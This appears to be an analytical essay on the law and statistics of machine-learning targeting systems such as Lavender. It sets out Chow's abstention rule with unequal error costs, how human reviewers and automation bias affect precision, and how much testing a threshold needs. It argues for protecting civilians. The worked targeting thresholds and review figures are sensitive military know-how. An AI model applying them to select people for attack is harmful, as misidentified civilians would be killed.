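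With an autonomous weapon, people and the machine share the four tasks. Sari's simplest example is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. It compares them with a stored library of hostile air defence systems and dives on the radar if it finds a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

| Task | What people do before launch | What the weapon does after launch |
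|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Assemble the library of hostile signals | Detects signals in its area |
| Assess reliability | Set how close a match must be | Compares each signal with the library |
| Decide legal status | Define hostile radars as military objectives | Applies that definition |
| Individuate | Nothing, as there is no specific target yet | Picks out one radar and attacks it |

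The last row is the basis of Sari's argument about timing. The duty applies to the specific object under attack, and nobody has found that object at launch. The operators therefore cannot fully meet the duty when they activate the weapon, and the weapon has to carry out part of it. The same is true of the proportionality assessment, because nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders around a target without knowing where the target is.

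Sari bases a second example on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance. Normally, the operator assigns each bomb its target. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for several types of vehicle, ranks those it finds and tracks one until impact. This version would rely on learned proxy features, so its accuracy would depend on how closely those features match the legal category. If it also adjusted its features or threshold after launch, it would begin to change the target definition that people had approved.

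### Whether people can verify before activation

The ICRC accepts that machines can perform technical tasks but insists that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. It argues that, since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, its users must assess in advance every strike it could make, over the whole area and period of its operation. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Under the treaty, users could direct other autonomous weapons only at objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present.

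Sari finds a contradiction in this position. If only humans may make the legal determinations, and no human can verify a specific target before the weapon has found one, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the ICRC stressed it was not seeking a ban on all autonomous weapons. Sari concludes that the ICRC must give up the claim that machines can never make legal assessments. In his view, a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level complies with the doubt rule if a reasonable commander would accept that level.

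The ICRC's partial answer is that if hostile warships are the only things in an area that could trigger the weapon, an assessment of the whole class also covers each ship. But this works only if the weapon never misidentifies anything else as a member of the class. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile. Such a missile would have been a lawful target, so no legal assessment of the class could have corrected the error. Sari therefore has the stronger argument about when verification ends.

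His solution depends on how reliable the machine is, and for attacks on people the ICRC's doubts are hard to answer. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender and one about to raise it to fire may look alike to a sensor, and a person can gain protection within seconds. A score for membership of an armed group does not indicate whether the member is surrendering.

Sari holds that, other things being equal, the duty of feasible precautions requires human involvement where humans could feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine. He would allow full delegation only if the machine can verify targets with no more than the permitted level of doubt and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

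On either view, people have to choose the threshold before launch and may have no chance to correct it afterwards, so it should suit the worst conditions the weapon could foreseeably meet in flight. A threshold acceptable over an empty road may be much too low an hour later, when the road has filled with people fleeing in the same kind of truck the enemy uses.

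## When the system should withhold a classification

A classifier that must answer either "target" or "not a target" cannot wait and learn more, as an attacker can. Engineers add this option by letting the system abstain, which means declining to classify a case and holding it for more information. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the standard rule for abstaining to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition. Under Chow's rule, a system answers only when the expected loss from its best answer is lower than the loss from abstaining.

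### Chow's rule with unequal errors

Suppose, to begin with, that a further look always reveals whether the person is a target, and that holding a case costs d. This covers the analysts' time, the delay and the chance that a fighter escapes in the meantime. If p is the calibrated probability that the person is a target, the three options have these expected costs:

- flag: (1 − p) × C_FP
- leave alone: p × C_FN
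- hold: d

Let p be the probability that a person belongs to the positive class, d the harm from withholding a classification, and C_FP and C_FN the harms from a false positive and a false negative. Flagging the person does no more expected harm than withholding when p ≥ 1 − d / C_FP. Leaving the person alone does no more expected harm than withholding when p ≤ d / C_FN. The system withholds a classification when p falls between these two thresholds.

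If each error carries a penalty of 1 and withholding a classification carries a penalty of 0.2, the system flags people whose probability of being a target is above 0.8, leaves alone those below 0.2 and withholds a classification for the rest, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). In targeting, the penalties for the two errors are far from equal. If the penalty is 99 for a false positive, 1 for a false negative and 0.2 for withholding, the system flags someone only above a probability of 1 − 0.2/99, or about 0.998. It still leaves alone anyone at or below 0.2.

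Without the option to hold, these losses would give a threshold of 0.99. Being able to look further at little loss therefore raises the certainty required for an attack, by an amount that depends on how small that loss is. This is the duty to take feasible precautions in decision-theoretic form, at least on Wolf's reading of "feasible".

| Cost of holding | Leave alone at or below | Flag at or above |
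|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9995 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 or more | just below 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the loss from holding is so high that holding is never worthwhile. In general, holding is worthwhile only if its loss is below C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN). When both errors have a loss of 1, this limit is 0.5, as in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). If the attacker can't take a further look, holding is no longer an option, and the threshold returns to 0.99 but no lower. RUSI hopes that analysts would corroborate even an almost certain identification, which Chow's rule would also require if the loss from corroborating were almost zero.

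The rule needs accurate probabilities only near the two limits, since the system holds a person at 0.5 and a person at 0.9 alike. Near the upper limit, they must be very accurate. If people with a score of 0.998 had an actual probability of 0.98, flagging each of them would have an expected loss of about 2, ten times the loss from holding. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that the rule performs badly when the estimates contain significant errors.

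### When the further look can be wrong

Real surveillance sometimes confirms a civilian as a target or clears a fighter. The harm from these mistakes belongs in the cost of holding, which then differs between civilians and targets. Let h_C be the average cost of holding a civilian and h_T that of holding a target. Formulas in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) then give the limits:

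flag if p ≥ (C_FP − h_C) / (C_FP − h_C + h_T)

leave alone if p ≤ h_C / (C_FN − h_T + h_C)

If the look wrongly confirms 1 per cent of civilians, h_C is 0.2 + 0.01 × 99, or 1.19. If it wrongly clears 5 per cent of targets, h_T is 0.2 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.25.

| Civilians wrongly confirmed | Targets wrongly cleared | Leave alone at or below | Flag at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.20 | 0.998 |
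| 1% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.87 | 0.997 |

An unreliable look hardly changes the upper limit but raises the lower one steeply. The look in the last row confirms 95 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of civilians, so by the odds form of Bayes' rule a confirmation multiplies the odds by 19. That would raise a man's probability of being a target from 0.8 to just under 0.99, which is still too low to attack him. The system should therefore leave him alone, although it would have held his case if the look were perfect. Unless other sources can add evidence, this look cannot justify an attack on anyone who starts below about 0.84.

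The result of a further review should never replace the classifier's score. Analysts have to combine the two, to the extent that they are independent, and compare the new probability with the threshold again. A review no more accurate than a coin toss would not change any probability, so the system should not withhold a classification to wait for one.

### Holding a case means not attacking

Chow's rule determines when the system should wait to classify someone, but not what happens to that person in the meantime or if better information never arrives. In civilian uses, a human usually decides. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), for example, models an official who decides without a prediction when the software abstains.

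In targeting, if the system withholds a classification and the timer expires, the default has to be not to attack. The system withholds a classification because the person's status is in doubt, so the doubt rule protects that person as a civilian. Even on the narrower "substantial doubt" reading, the commander has to assess the available information, and an expired timer adds no information about the person's status.

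A design that passes uncertain cases to the next stage reverses the default. With costs of 99, 1 and 0.2, the system would flag nobody in the invented district and hold 60 people (the 20 at 0.9 and the 40 at 0.5), 22 of them civilians. If the software forwards held cases to the officers who approve strikes, those officers receive the same list that a threshold of 0.5 would have produced. The lower limit of 0.2, meant to select cases for a second look, becomes the threshold for attack. Human reviewers might remove some of the 22 civilians, but they would have to show that each one is not a target.

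The interface can cause this reversal without anyone intending it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) infers from the Israeli military's technical description that Lavender uses pre-set parameters to fill a viewable layer with persons of interest. If that is right, much depends on whether the display separates well-supported cases from doubtful ones, and on what analysts must establish before a person shown there can become a target.

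Developers also have to choose the default for uncertain cases by its effect on the attack. If Devitt and colleagues' software cannot tell whether a tent bears a red cross, it should block the strike, so it has to count the uncertain case as a detection. A classifier that looks for fighters must instead treat an uncertain case as no detection. Nobody can gather more information for an autonomous weapon after launch, so if its classifier abstains, the weapon has to hold fire or break off the attack.

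This default will let some fighters escape, and some of them will kill. But it limits only what the software's output can justify. A soldier who sees a man raise a rifle has his own evidence and doesn't need a classification to defend himself.

### Error and coverage

A classifier that can abstain is a selective classifier, and its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising its confidence threshold usually lowers the error rate among its answers, but it also lowers coverage. Besides Chow's method of penalizing abstention, Franc and colleagues describe two other ways to choose the balance. Developers can cap the error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. All three methods lead to the same kind of rule, which answers cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off. With a minimum coverage, however, the cut-off depends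 on how many cases are easy. If the evidence gets worse, the system answers more doubtful cases to maintain coverage, without anyone deciding that it should.

Coverage and error rates can also hide what matters most in targeting. The table compares two selective classifiers in the invented district. One requires 90 per cent confidence for either answer, and the other uses Chow's rule with costs of 99, 1 and 0.2.

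| | 90% confidence for either answer | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 20 | 0 |
| People held | 40 | 60 |
| People left alone | 940 | 940 |
| Coverage | 96% | 94% |
| Error rate among answers | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Civilians flagged | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 218 | 24 |

The two systems have almost the same coverage and error rate, but the first does nine times as much harm because it requires no more certainty to attack a person than to spare him. Research on selective classification mostly counts all errors equally, so its results show how well systems detect their own errors but not whether they avoid the deadly ones.

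### How far real systems fall short

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. If a classifier is right in 80 per cent of cases, its ideal version could answer those 80 per cent without error. If it had to answer 90 per cent of cases (90 per cent coverage), it would include some wrong answers, and its accuracy would be 80/90, or about 89 per cent. The gap between the ideal and real systems is the difference in their accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage.

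They attribute the gap to five causes. The available evidence may not settle a case, the model may be too simple, or its confidence scores may rank cases in the wrong order. The sample used to set and measure the cut-off may be too small. Finally, training may be imperfect or conditions may have changed since. The first cause can have a large effect. When a small language model answered exam questions, the average gap was 1.8 percentage points on the clearest quarter and 31.6 points on the most ambiguous quarter. Abstention therefore worked worst on ambiguous questions, and ambiguous cases are where a targeting system would need it most.

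Better calibration does little to close the gap. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports results for a small network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant to correct its overconfidence, cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but reduced the gap only from 8.6 to 8.5 percentage points. Averaging five separately trained networks left a larger calibration error, 0.019, but reduced the gap to 6.5 points.

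Most recalibration changes the scores but not their order, so at any given coverage the system answers the same cases. In the invented district, recalibration could correct a wrong score for the group of 40, but it could not separate the 20 fighters in that group from the 20 civilians. Averaging several networks can change the order, because the networks disagree more about some cases than about others. Some recalibration makes the selection of cases worse. Rabanser and Papernot warn against sorting scores into a few bins, because every case in a bin then gets the same score and the system can only choose among them at random. If Lavender's reported scale of 1 to 100 used whole numbers, it could not have distinguished 0.99 from 0.998.

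Targeting still needs calibration because Chow's limits are probabilities, but the number of fighters the system can place above the upper limit depends on how well it ranks people.

Abstention can be nearly useless if the system is poor at ranking its decisions by how likely they are to be correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether security filters for AI systems have decided correctly. One model, which used a heavily compressed form of the data, beat a random ranking by 18 to 35 per cent on a summary measure. But when the researchers allowed at most 10 per cent errors, it could keep only 14.4 per cent of one filter's decisions and less than 2 per cent of two others'. An army that allowed only 1 per cent errors would keep even fewer decisions.

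### Ranking by likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, try to improve the ranking of cases. They apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the theorem behind the rule that caps one kind of error, to whether the classifier's answer is right. The best score for a case is a likelihood ratio, which divides how common such cases are among the classifier's correct answers by how common they are among its wrong ones. Ranking cases by this score lets through the fewest wrong answers for any share of correct answers that the system keeps.

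Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh approximate it using labelled training cases. One method, Δ-MDS, fits bell-shaped distributions to the correctly and the wrongly classified cases and measures how far a new case is from each. Another, Δ-KNN, compares the new case's average distance to the nearest correctly classified cases with its average distance to the nearest wrongly classified ones, typically using 25 to 50 of each. The best results came from adding the score from one of these methods to a measure of the classifier's confidence, often the margin between its top two answers.

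The table shows results under unchanged conditions. A score of 0 is the ideal ranking, and 1 is no better than abstaining at random. CLIP and EVA are image models that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and DistilBERT is a language model.

| Model and task | Standard confidence | Margin alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, photographs | 0.542 | 0.246 | 0.187 |
| EVA, photographs | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
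| DistilBERT, product reviews | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.354 |

For the image models, most of the improvement came from switching to the margin, an older method. A targeting classifier with only two classes would not gain from that switch, because the margin and the standard confidence would rank all cases identically (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026, *The Margin Knows the Background*). Any benefit would have to come from the distance scores, which depend on known mistakes. When Heng and Soh used only 0.1 per cent of the labelled photographs, the best combination for CLIP did no better than the margin alone. An armed force seldom learns which of its flags were wrong, and the mistakes it does discover are unlikely to be typical.

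### Confident errors and uneven abstention

Abstention affects some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that deferring uncertain cases is not neutral, because uncertainty is concentrated in groups with little data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) finds that abstention based on confidence has a disparate impact on small subgroups. If the default is not to attack, a person the system declines to classify will not be attacked based on its output, but he may live under surveillance for months. If the system passes uncertain cases on, the same people face a higher risk of attack simply because the developers had little data on people like them.

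Sahoo and colleagues measured the effect on pictures of land and water birds, some shown against the wrong background. They set one cut-off so that three image models would answer about 80 per cent of cases. The models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the worst-served group than on average. For one model, 9.8 per cent of all answers were wrong, but 28.1 per cent were wrong in the group with the most errors. A rule that ignored the groups but had the same overall error rate would have been wrong 22.7 per cent of the time in that group. The models' confidence partly reflected whether bird and background matched, so a misleading background could lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

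These groups were backgrounds, not people, but a civilian who lives and works among militants may be in a similar position. Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist in the SKYNET slides, had one of the highest scores. Abstention would not have protected him, because it protects only people about whom the system is uncertain.

No general remedy exists yet. A different confidence score narrowed the coverage gap on the bird pictures to between 4 and 6 points, but it raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On another set of images, it raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. Developers therefore have to check coverage and errors for each group separately. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this takes far more test data than a single overall check.

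### When too many cases are waiting

A strict upper limit can leave many people unclassified. If 1 per cent of a population of 2.3 million scored between 0.2 and 0.998, analysts would have 23,000 cases to examine. At half an hour per case, 50 analysts working ten hours a day would need 23 days.

A long queue increases the harm from holding a case, because every case waits longer. If the loss assigned to holding rises from 0.2 to 0.5, Chow's rule lowers the upper limit only from 0.998 to 0.995 but raises the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.5. An overloaded attacker should therefore respond mainly by leaving more people alone.

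Reports from Gaza describe pressure against withholding classifications. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the +972 investigation, Israel had historically allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the person was a senior Hamas operative. The investigation's sources, whose accounts are disputed, said that superiors pressed for more targets during the war and that the threshold fell.

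The effect of such a demand depends on whether commanders count answers or flags. If they required the system to answer 97 per cent of cases in the invented district, it could withhold a classification for only 30 people. At a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the least harmful way to comply would be to leave alone 30 of the people at 0.5, and the system would still flag nobody. If they required 50 flags instead, the system would have to flag all 20 people at 0.9 and 30 of those at 0.5, and about 17 of the 50 would be civilians.

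Commanders can set targets for how quickly analysts resolve cases, but not for how many flags the system produces. When there are more cases than analysts can review, the software should drop the lowest-scoring cases from the queue first. No one should be put on an attack list just because their case has waited too long.

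## What human review of flagged targets corrects

In a decision support system, a person can reject a wrong flag before anyone attacks. But reviewers also make both kinds of error, sometimes approving a civilian as a target or rejecting a fighter. A reviewer is in effect a second classifier that sorts only the cases the first one flagged.

### Two classifiers in a row

Reports about Lavender imply a list of 37,000 flags, of which 3,700 are wrong. Suppose reviewers reject half of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the right ones.

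| | Fighters | Civilians | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the software's list | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| Rejected in review | 1,665 | 1,850 | |
| Approved for attack | 31,635 | 1,850 | 94.5% |

Review halves the number of civilians on the list, but about one in 18 approved people is still a civilian. Almost half of the people the reviewers reject are fighters, so a commander who counts only lost targets may think the review is wasteful.

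If 90 per cent of flags are right, and reviewers approve 95 per cent of the right flags and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, then by Bayes' rule an approval multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, raising them from 9 to 1 to about 17 to 1. For 99 per cent of approved flags to be right, reviewers who still approved 95 per cent of the right flags would have to reject about 91 per cent of the wrong ones.

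Commanders may also lower the threshold because a review exists. In an earlier example, 10 per cent of a list of 20,000 names were wrong, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names, of which 30 per cent were wrong. If the same reviewers check the longer list, they approve 3,550 civilians as targets, and precision is 89 per cent. The shorter list, with no review, had 2,000 civilians and a precision of 90 per cent.

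### When reviewers repeat the machine's mistakes

The software flags civilians whose data resemble a fighter's, and a reviewer who reads the same phone records will often see the same resemblance. If nothing in the records distinguishes the 3,700 civilians on the list from the fighters, reviewers will reject both at the same rate. If they reject 5 per cent, they remove 185 civilians and 1,665 fighters, and the list's precision stays at 90 per cent.

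The table shows what happens if reviewers catch half of the wrong flags they can distinguish from right ones and 5 per cent of those they can't.

| Wrong flags that look just like right ones | Civilians rejected | Civilians approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,850 | 1,850 | 94.5% |
| Half | 1,018 | 2,682 | 92.2% |
| All | 185 | 3,515 | 90.0% |

A second reviewer as good as the first would raise precision from 94.5 to 97 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but would add little if both read the same misleading file.

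Reviewers may not know that the evidence they check comes from the same source as the target's score. According to a former senior officer's account in the NZ Herald, reports to Israel's military leaders did not indicate whether analysts or AI systems had produced the intelligence. An internal audit found that some of the army's Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang. If a tool misreads a message, the error could raise a man's score and then appear in his file as separate confirmation.

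### Plausibility checks and new evidence

Wolf distinguishes two ways for a reviewer to detect a wrong flag. The first is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the underlying data and judges whether the result looks right. Wolf doubts that the reviewer could retrace the whole calculation in the time that military operations usually allow. The second way is to check a feature that the software has not used.

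A plausibility test can catch a visible mistake, such as a file that merges two people's records. It is weak at catching a wrong flag on a journalist or a fighter's relative whose genuine data fit the pattern. In those cases, the reviewer needs new evidence, such as drone footage or a source who knows the person. The evidence has to reveal a feature that separates the fighters on the list from the civilians, and the reviewer has to establish that feature reliably. Wolf adds that such a check takes time and leads reviewers to reject some real targets.

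### The reported check of Lavender's flags

The check Abraham's sources described belongs to Wolf's second type. Officers confirmed that the person was male, because the army knew of no female operatives and assumed a flag on a woman was an error. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Common Dreams reports that, according to B., the senior officer, reviewers did more at first but later checked only the target's sex. *Lavender Unveiled* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes an officer who said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping his approval.

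This check catches wrongly flagged women and removes almost no real targets, but it leaves every wrongly flagged man and boy on the list. If 370 of the 3,700 people wrongly flagged were women, removing them all would raise precision from 90 to 90.9 per cent. For the check to raise precision to 99 per cent, more than nine in ten of those wrongly flagged would have to be women. That is unlikely, because software trained on male militants probably gives most women low scores already. The check also misses the error B. called the most common, which is that another man is using a militant's phone.

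At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work, or less than half a day for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. At half an hour each, it would take them 37 days. Under a pen name, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit wrote a 2021 book that, according to Abraham, described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

According to The Conversation, Israel disputes these accounts and says its analysts must examine targets independently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also think the account of decisions made within seconds is probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post's investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the main problem was the threshold and the rules around it rather than hasty reviewers.

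Even Abraham's account is only partly about reviewers who trusted a machine too much. His sources also said the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish such orders from a reviewer's own bias. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little if their orders were to check only one feature.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow the system's wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a wrong flag, or fail to act because it has given no warning.

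In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave advice, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

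People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice in about 20 per cent of rounds. The share was 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right switched in 18 per cent of rounds, while those who got none right switched in over 25 per cent. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about two percentage points. The results suggest that a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance on it, although switching was not necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was right.

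Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in about 8 per cent of rounds (uncertainty range 4 to 12 per cent) and the comparison group in 18 per cent (15 to 21 per cent). These figures are adjusted for differences such as age and AI background.

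The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all rounds. Only about half the advice was correct, so participants must have kept their original answer in roughly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Many had probably already given the right answer, so the figure is weak evidence that they distrusted the AI.

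The cadets' low error rate may not carry over to a target list. They could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, but phone records do not directly show whether someone belongs to an armed group. The cadets also answered before seeing the advice, while someone reviewing a flag starts with the machine's answer. An armed force could have reviewers answer first too, by mixing flagged and unflagged files and hiding the scores until reviewers have recorded a judgement.

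Professional experience may make reviewers less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

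But wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, cites a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 80 and 20 per cent correctly. Judging a target file is probably more like reading a mammogram than matching aircraft shapes, because the reviewer often has to interpret ambiguous evidence.

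### Why rare errors escape attention

Half of the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, compared with a reported one in ten of Lavender's flags. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review of earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Research on visual search has found a similar effect without any machine advice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. Reviewing files is a different task, but someone who has approved 99 correct flags in a row has similar reason to expect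 the next one to be correct.

Better software can therefore make reviewers less useful. Suppose an improved system makes 370 wrong flags in 37,000, and reviewers now catch 20 per cent of them instead of half. They approve 296 civilians as targets, far fewer than the 1,850 in the first example, but they save only 74. If they still reject 5 per cent of the right flags, they reject about 25 fighters for each civilian they save. That is worthwhile if killing a civilian is judged 99 times as bad as missing a fighter, but not if it is judged 9 times as bad.

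### What reviewers can add

People can find errors that the software has missed. Israeli staff reportedly found some wrong flags when their task was to check a sample of Lavender's output for errors. Opinio Juris similarly argues that the output might be a useful starting point if the army had enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people further.

Human judgement can also introduce errors. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A review procedure can guard against this by letting reviewers remove names from a list but not add them. Anyone who wants to add a name should have to make a separate case with its own evidence.

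Software can help reviewers look for reasons not to attack. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, draw on studies of several thousand incidents of civilian harm by CNA, an American research organisation. They propose four kinds of alert:

- people have entered the area around the target
- the scene has changed since planners estimated the harm to civilians, for example because more vehicles are parked near a building
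- the vehicle that operators are tracking is no longer the one they started with
- a protected symbol, such as a red cross, is visible

The first alert addresses a common mistake, which is that operators concentrating on a target can overlook people who walk into view. The third can show that operators are about to hit the wrong vehicle. These tools could give reviewers independent information because they use recent images rather than the records that produced the original score.

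Lewis and Ilachinski examine the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces had mistaken an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for a bomber. They conclude that several of the proposed tools might have helped prevent the strike, though they call their work a first step. An alert about the children could have stopped the strike without correcting the mistake about Ahmadi, so it would not have saved him if he had been alone.

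Alerts can also lead to the second form of automation bias. Operators who learn to rely on them may take the absence of an alert to mean that no civilians are present. The display should show when the camera's view is blocked or the image is old, and operators should still have to check for civilians themselves.

### The conditions for a useful review

Reviewers need enough time to find evidence against a flag. Andersin cites research that time pressure increases automation bias, and argues that a constant stream of recommendations can itself create a sense of urgency. But staffing has fallen. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026, 20 people using the American Maven Smart System matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If the smaller team handles as many targets, each person handles about 100 times as many. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress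 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An attacker who lacks reviewers should hold the unreviewed cases rather than shorten the check.

Reviewers also need the authority to reject targets. Under the doubt rule, they don't have to prove that a flagged person is a civilian, so a rejection should stand unless someone produces new evidence. Commanders who judge reviewers by the number of targets approved will discourage rejections even if the written procedure allows them.

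Finally, reviewers need to learn when they were wrong, but in war they seldom do. Unless somebody investigates a strike, a civilian it killed may remain recorded as a militant, which makes both the software and the reviewer look right. RUSI found no indication that the Israeli military had a process for correcting its model during operations.

Airports test security staff by inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they inspect. An armed force could similarly test its reviewers by inserting the files of known civilians among the flags, with safeguards to keep them off any attack list. The files would have to resemble those of civilians whom the software wrongly flags, since ordinary files would make the test too easy. The results would show what share of wrong flags reviewers catch. Until an armed force has measured that share, it should set the threshold as if reviewers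 caught no wrong flags.

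## How much testing a threshold needs

Suppose an army checks 100 randomly chosen flags and finds no civilian among them. If 1 per cent of the system's flags were wrong, the army would still find no errors in 37 per cent of such checks. The clean result therefore cannot rule out an error rate of 1 per cent, and lower rates are even harder to rule out.

### Bounding an error rate

If e is the share of flags that are wrong, the chance of finding no errors among n independent flags is (1 − e)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out an error rate at 95 per cent confidence if it would produce a result this good at most 5 per cent of the time. Showing that at most 1 per cent of flags are wrong therefore takes 299 flags with no errors, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Showing that at most 0.1 per cent are wrong takes 2,995 flags with no errors. Dividing 3 by the error rate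 gives nearly the same numbers.

The 95 per cent is the minimum chance that a system that breaks the limit will fail the test, not the chance that a system that passes is within the limit. If an army tests 20 systems that all break the limit slightly, about one will pass.

Every error found raises the number of flags the army has to check.

| Wrong flags found | Flags needed to show that at most 1% are wrong |
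|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The army has to choose its row before testing. If it plans to check 299 flags but extends the test to 473 if it finds one error, a system with a 1 per cent error rate gets two chances to pass and does so nearly 8 per cent of the time.

Bounding a false positive rate takes many more cases because the rate has to be so low. To show that it is no higher than the 0.012 per cent in the example of 2.3 million people, testers must run the system on about 25,000 confirmed non-targets without it flagging any. Checking a sample of flags takes less than one-eightieth as many cases, but the flags must come from the population where the army will use the system, so the army must first run the software there without acting on its output.

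A test of 25,000 civilians also gives little information about small groups. If the civilians are drawn at random from a population of 2.27 million that includes 1,000 journalists, the test will include about 11 journalists. Even if the system flags none of them, the false positive rate for journalists could be as high as 24 per cent.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Neighbouring frames of a drone video show the same vehicle, and flags on several members of a family may come from one shared phone. If 300 flags fall into groups of ten that are always right or wrong together, the army has effectively checked only 30 independent cases, and finding no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent.

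### Why a good system can fail the test

A system can meet the army's limit and still fail the test. If 0.5 per cent of its flags are wrong, half of what the army allows, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 flags without an error. Even if only 0.1 per cent are wrong, it fails about one time in four. A larger test that tolerates some errors gives a good system a better chance of passing.

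Priye and colleagues calculate how large such a test must be. In their main example, each group of cases must have a precision of at least 90 per cent, and the chance of wrongly certifying any group must be no more than 5 per cent. A single group with a true error rate of 5 per cent then needs 179 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. By the exact binomial formula, it passes with up to 11 errors.

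| Groups | True error rate | Cases needed per group | Cases needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

More groups mean more chances to certify a bad one, so each test has to be stricter. With 50 groups, keeping the overall chance of a wrong certificate to 5 per cent means allowing each group only a 0.1 per cent chance. The number of cases each group needs grows much more slowly than the number of groups, because large chance deviations quickly become very rare as a sample grows. Going from one group to 500 slightly more than triples the cases needed per group.

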